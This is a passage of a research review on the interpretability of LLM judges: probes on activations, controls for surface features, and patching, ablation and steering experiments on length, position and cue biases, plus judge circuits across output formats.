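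To check this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, covering length, position, formatting and wording. They estimated how the activations vary with these features, subtracted that variation and trained the probe on the remainder. For example, if one activation tends to rise by 0.3 for every extra 100 words, they subtract 0.3 per 100 words. A probe that had learned only about length should then do no better than one trained on shuffled labels.

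With the control, the probe's accuracy on LLMBar fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. Surface features therefore account for about half of the probe's advantage over chance. The probe's accuracy with the control is still well above the verdicts' 45.6%, and above the 54.4% that reversing every verdict would give.

The control covers only the features the researchers measured, so the remaining signal could still include something superficial, such as tone. The probes also transferred badly. Applying a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2 lowered accuracy by 29 points, although a probe trained on several datasets together gained about three points on a new dataset. A probe that had found the judge's general assessment of quality should have transferred better, so these probes probably learned, in part, what separates good answers from bad ones in a particular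 benchmark.

### Scoring one answer at a time

The probes helped most on benchmarks where length predicts the human label, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore expected the probes to have no advantage when a judge scores a single answer against a rubric, since there is no second answer that could be longer or come first. They tested this on two datasets of human rubric scores for answers in Indian languages and found no advantage.

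This fits their explanation, but correlations with human scores were close to zero for both the judges' own scores (−0.006 and 0.013) and the probes (0.017 and −0.053). The judges may have had no useful information about these answers, or 80 human scores per dataset may have been too few to train a probe. Rubric scoring also has its own surface cues. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that LLM judges favour score options in certain positions in the rubric's list.

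Probes did help with rubric scoring in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters, scored the 1,600 news summaries in the SummEval benchmark from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each criterion. The researchers compared these scores with the median rating from three experts.

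They then used sparse autoencoders to turn the judge's own activations before each score into features. Wedgwood and colleagues had instead found features in text embeddings. For each criterion, the researchers kept the features that were active disproportionately often on summaries the experts had rated high, or on those they had rated low. This left 42 to 87 features for Gemma and 44 to 75 for Qwen, compared with about 2 to 6 after they shuffled the ratings.

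Finally, they trained an ordinal probe on the selected features. This kind of probe takes the order of the ratings into account, so it treats 4 as closer to 5 than to 1. The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 held-out summaries. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance and a negative value means systematic disagreement. The fourth column shows the agreement for a regression trained on the same expert ratings, whose only inputs are the probabilities the judge gave to each possible score.

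| Criterion | Judge | Reported score | Refitted score probabilities | Probe on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Gemma 3 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Coherence | Qwen 3.5 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | Gemma 3 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Consistency | Qwen 3.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | Gemma 3 | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Fluency | Qwen 3.5 | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | Gemma 3 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
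| Relevance | Qwen 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The probe beat the reported score in seven of the eight rows, though both relevance gains could be noise. The gap was largest for fluency, but refitting the score probabilities, which uses no activations, closed 82% of it for Gemma and 71% for Qwen. Most of the fluency gap therefore came from how the judges used the scale. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5 for fluency, and Gemma matched their score only 13% of the time.

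The judges may even have been following the rubric, which penalises formatting and capitalisation problems, since the summaries are entirely in lower case. The experts apparently overlooked this, much as experienced essay markers may overlook the literal wording of a scale. If the judges were following the rubric, Gemma's low scores accurately reflected its literal assessment, and the probe learned the experts' convention of overlooking the lower case.

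The features don't identify the judges' criteria either. Automatic descriptions of Gemma's selected features mostly mention numbers, code or unrelated topics, and only a few concern writing quality. A small language model wrote those descriptions from general text, so they could leave out what a feature does during judging.

Haldar and colleagues also found that each criterion had its own set of features. When they selected features on two halves of the training data, Gemma's sets overlapped by 86% for the same criterion and 62% for different criteria. They conclude that the judges distinguish the four criteria. But they used different expert ratings to select each criterion's features, so the sets would differ even if the judge's activations were the same under all four prompts.

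### Changing a component

A probe can't show whether the information it finds affects the verdict. To test that, researchers change the activations while the judge is running. They can add a vector to the activations (steering), remove a component's contribution (ablation), or copy in activations from another run (patching).

Suppose a judge prefers the same answer in both orders, so it replies "A" in one run and "B" in the other. A researcher copies one layer's activations from the second run into the first and lets the later layers run as usual. If the reply changes to "B", the copied activations were enough to determine it. Across the 41 judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested, the median depth at which this patching first flipped most verdicts was 58% of the way through the layers. The verdict could not be decoded with the logit lens until 91%. The 58% figure is approximate because it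 comes from ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

They also located some of the pathways behind position and length bias. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. Removing the heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%. They also found a direction in the activations that tracked length, and removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11.

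However, removing the length direction did not change the judge's agreement with human labels. If length bias had been overriding an otherwise sound assessment, agreement should have increased.

The same kind of experiment can measure the effect of irrelevant labels, which judges often don't mention in their explanations. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added notes about other reviewers' opinions to otherwise identical answers. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 1.56 points on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. A note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about half a point.

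For several such cues, the researchers compared activations with and without the cue to find a direction v, and then steered the judge along it:

h′ = h + αv

With a positive α, the judge marked down answers that had no cue, and with a negative α, it restored the scores of answers with the cue to nearly their original values. Random vectors of the same size had effects at least ten times smaller.

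Directions from different cues partly substituted for one another. The right cue's direction had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of a wrong cue's, but a wrong cue's direction still had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random vector. Part of each direction's effect may therefore be to lower scores in general. Xu and colleagues claim only that steering along these directions is sufficient to control the score, and leave open whether the cue normally acts through them.

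Steering can also reverse correct verdicts. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), three of four steering vectors reversed 97% of the votes in which a judge had wrongly favoured its own answer, but some vectors also reversed many votes in which the judge's own answer deserved to win.

### Judge circuits and output formats

The same judge can seem to contradict itself when the output format changes. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) give an example with two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These replies may not conflict, since a 3 is not a clear yes, but they raise the question of whether the format changes the judge's assessment or only how the judge reports it.

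One study looked for judge circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's components that account for a rating. It used pairs of nearly identical prompts that deserve different ratings and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference. It then ran the model on one prompt while restoring the most important connections to their values from the other. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

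The circuits for ratings and for yes/no labels shared some components, mostly in the middle and late layers. The paper calls these shared components the Latent Evaluator. Other components, mostly in late layers, belonged to only one format. According to the paper, the shared components form the assessment, and the format-specific ones turn it into a reply.

The researchers tested this by recording the shared components' activations during a prompt that deserved 5 out of 5 and inserting them into a labelling prompt that deserved a negative reply. If the shared components carry the assessment, the reply should become positive. The table shows how often this happened on the three tasks with the most data.

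| Model | Similar sentences | Whether one sentence implies another | Restaurant and business reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 4.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 4.2% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The account works very well for Qwen2.5-7B but not in most other cases. Feldhus and colleagues think the inserted pattern often fails to work in the format-specific components, especially with three possible labels. They acknowledge that the shared components' activations might instead depend on the format, in which case the assessment itself would differ between formats. Their steering experiments favour the first explanation.

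Removing the shared components made the ratings collapse. In four of the five models, it generally damaged factual knowledge less than removing the same number of random components did. Removing the shared components lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one set of yes/no knowledge questions from 66.5% to 58.0%, while removing random components lowered it to 47.2%. But the random components could come from early layers, where removal may do more general damage, so this is only moderate evidence that the shared components specialise in judging.

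### Information that is present and information the judge uses

Mukherjee and Sitaram keep apart three claims that are easy to run together:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Status in their study |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about the human preference | A probe predicts the preference on new pairs | Supported |
| A component influences the verdict | Changing the component changes the verdict | Supported |
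| The judge used the information that the probe found | That same information helped to produce the verdict in an ordinary run | Open |

Activations can contain information that the judge doesn't need for its verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) trained probes to predict whether a judge would choose a different answer if the two answers swapped places. For four small judges, the probes' AUC was between 0.62 and 0.85, higher than that of a predictor combining the judge's stated confidence, its score probabilities, its choice and the answer lengths. The probes probably work because the activations for close calls differ from those for easy ones, not because the judge uses a prediction of its own inconsistency to decide.

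Evidence for the first two claims doesn't establish the third, because the probe and the intervention may involve different information. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's study, how early patching could change a judge's verdict was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much the probe improved on the verdict. On LLMBar, the probe was right and the verdict wrong in at least 39% of cases on average, so the information the probe used didn't decide those verdicts.

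This matters when the criteria a judge applies differ from the ones it states. Haldar and colleagues point out that we can't determine from a low agreement score whether the judge failed to form an assessment or failed to report it. For example, a company's judge might choose tidy answers when the instructions ask for correct ones. If a probe can't identify the correct answer from the activations, the judge may not have worked it out, and the company probably needs a stronger model. If the probe can identify it, fine-tuning the judge or changing how it reports its verdict is more likely to help.

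Whether a simple probe can read an assessment from the judge's activations would not settle whether the judge formed that assessment. The probe can miss information that the activations encode in a complicated way. It can also succeed by combining information that the judge encoded but never combined itself.

Users of a closed model can't run any of these tests, because they receive text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations. Only the developers of Claude or GPT-6.1-sol could run the tests on those models. Even among open models, Mukherjee and Sitaram could not intervene on the five judges with 70 billion parameters or more, so their findings about pathways may not hold for the largest judges.
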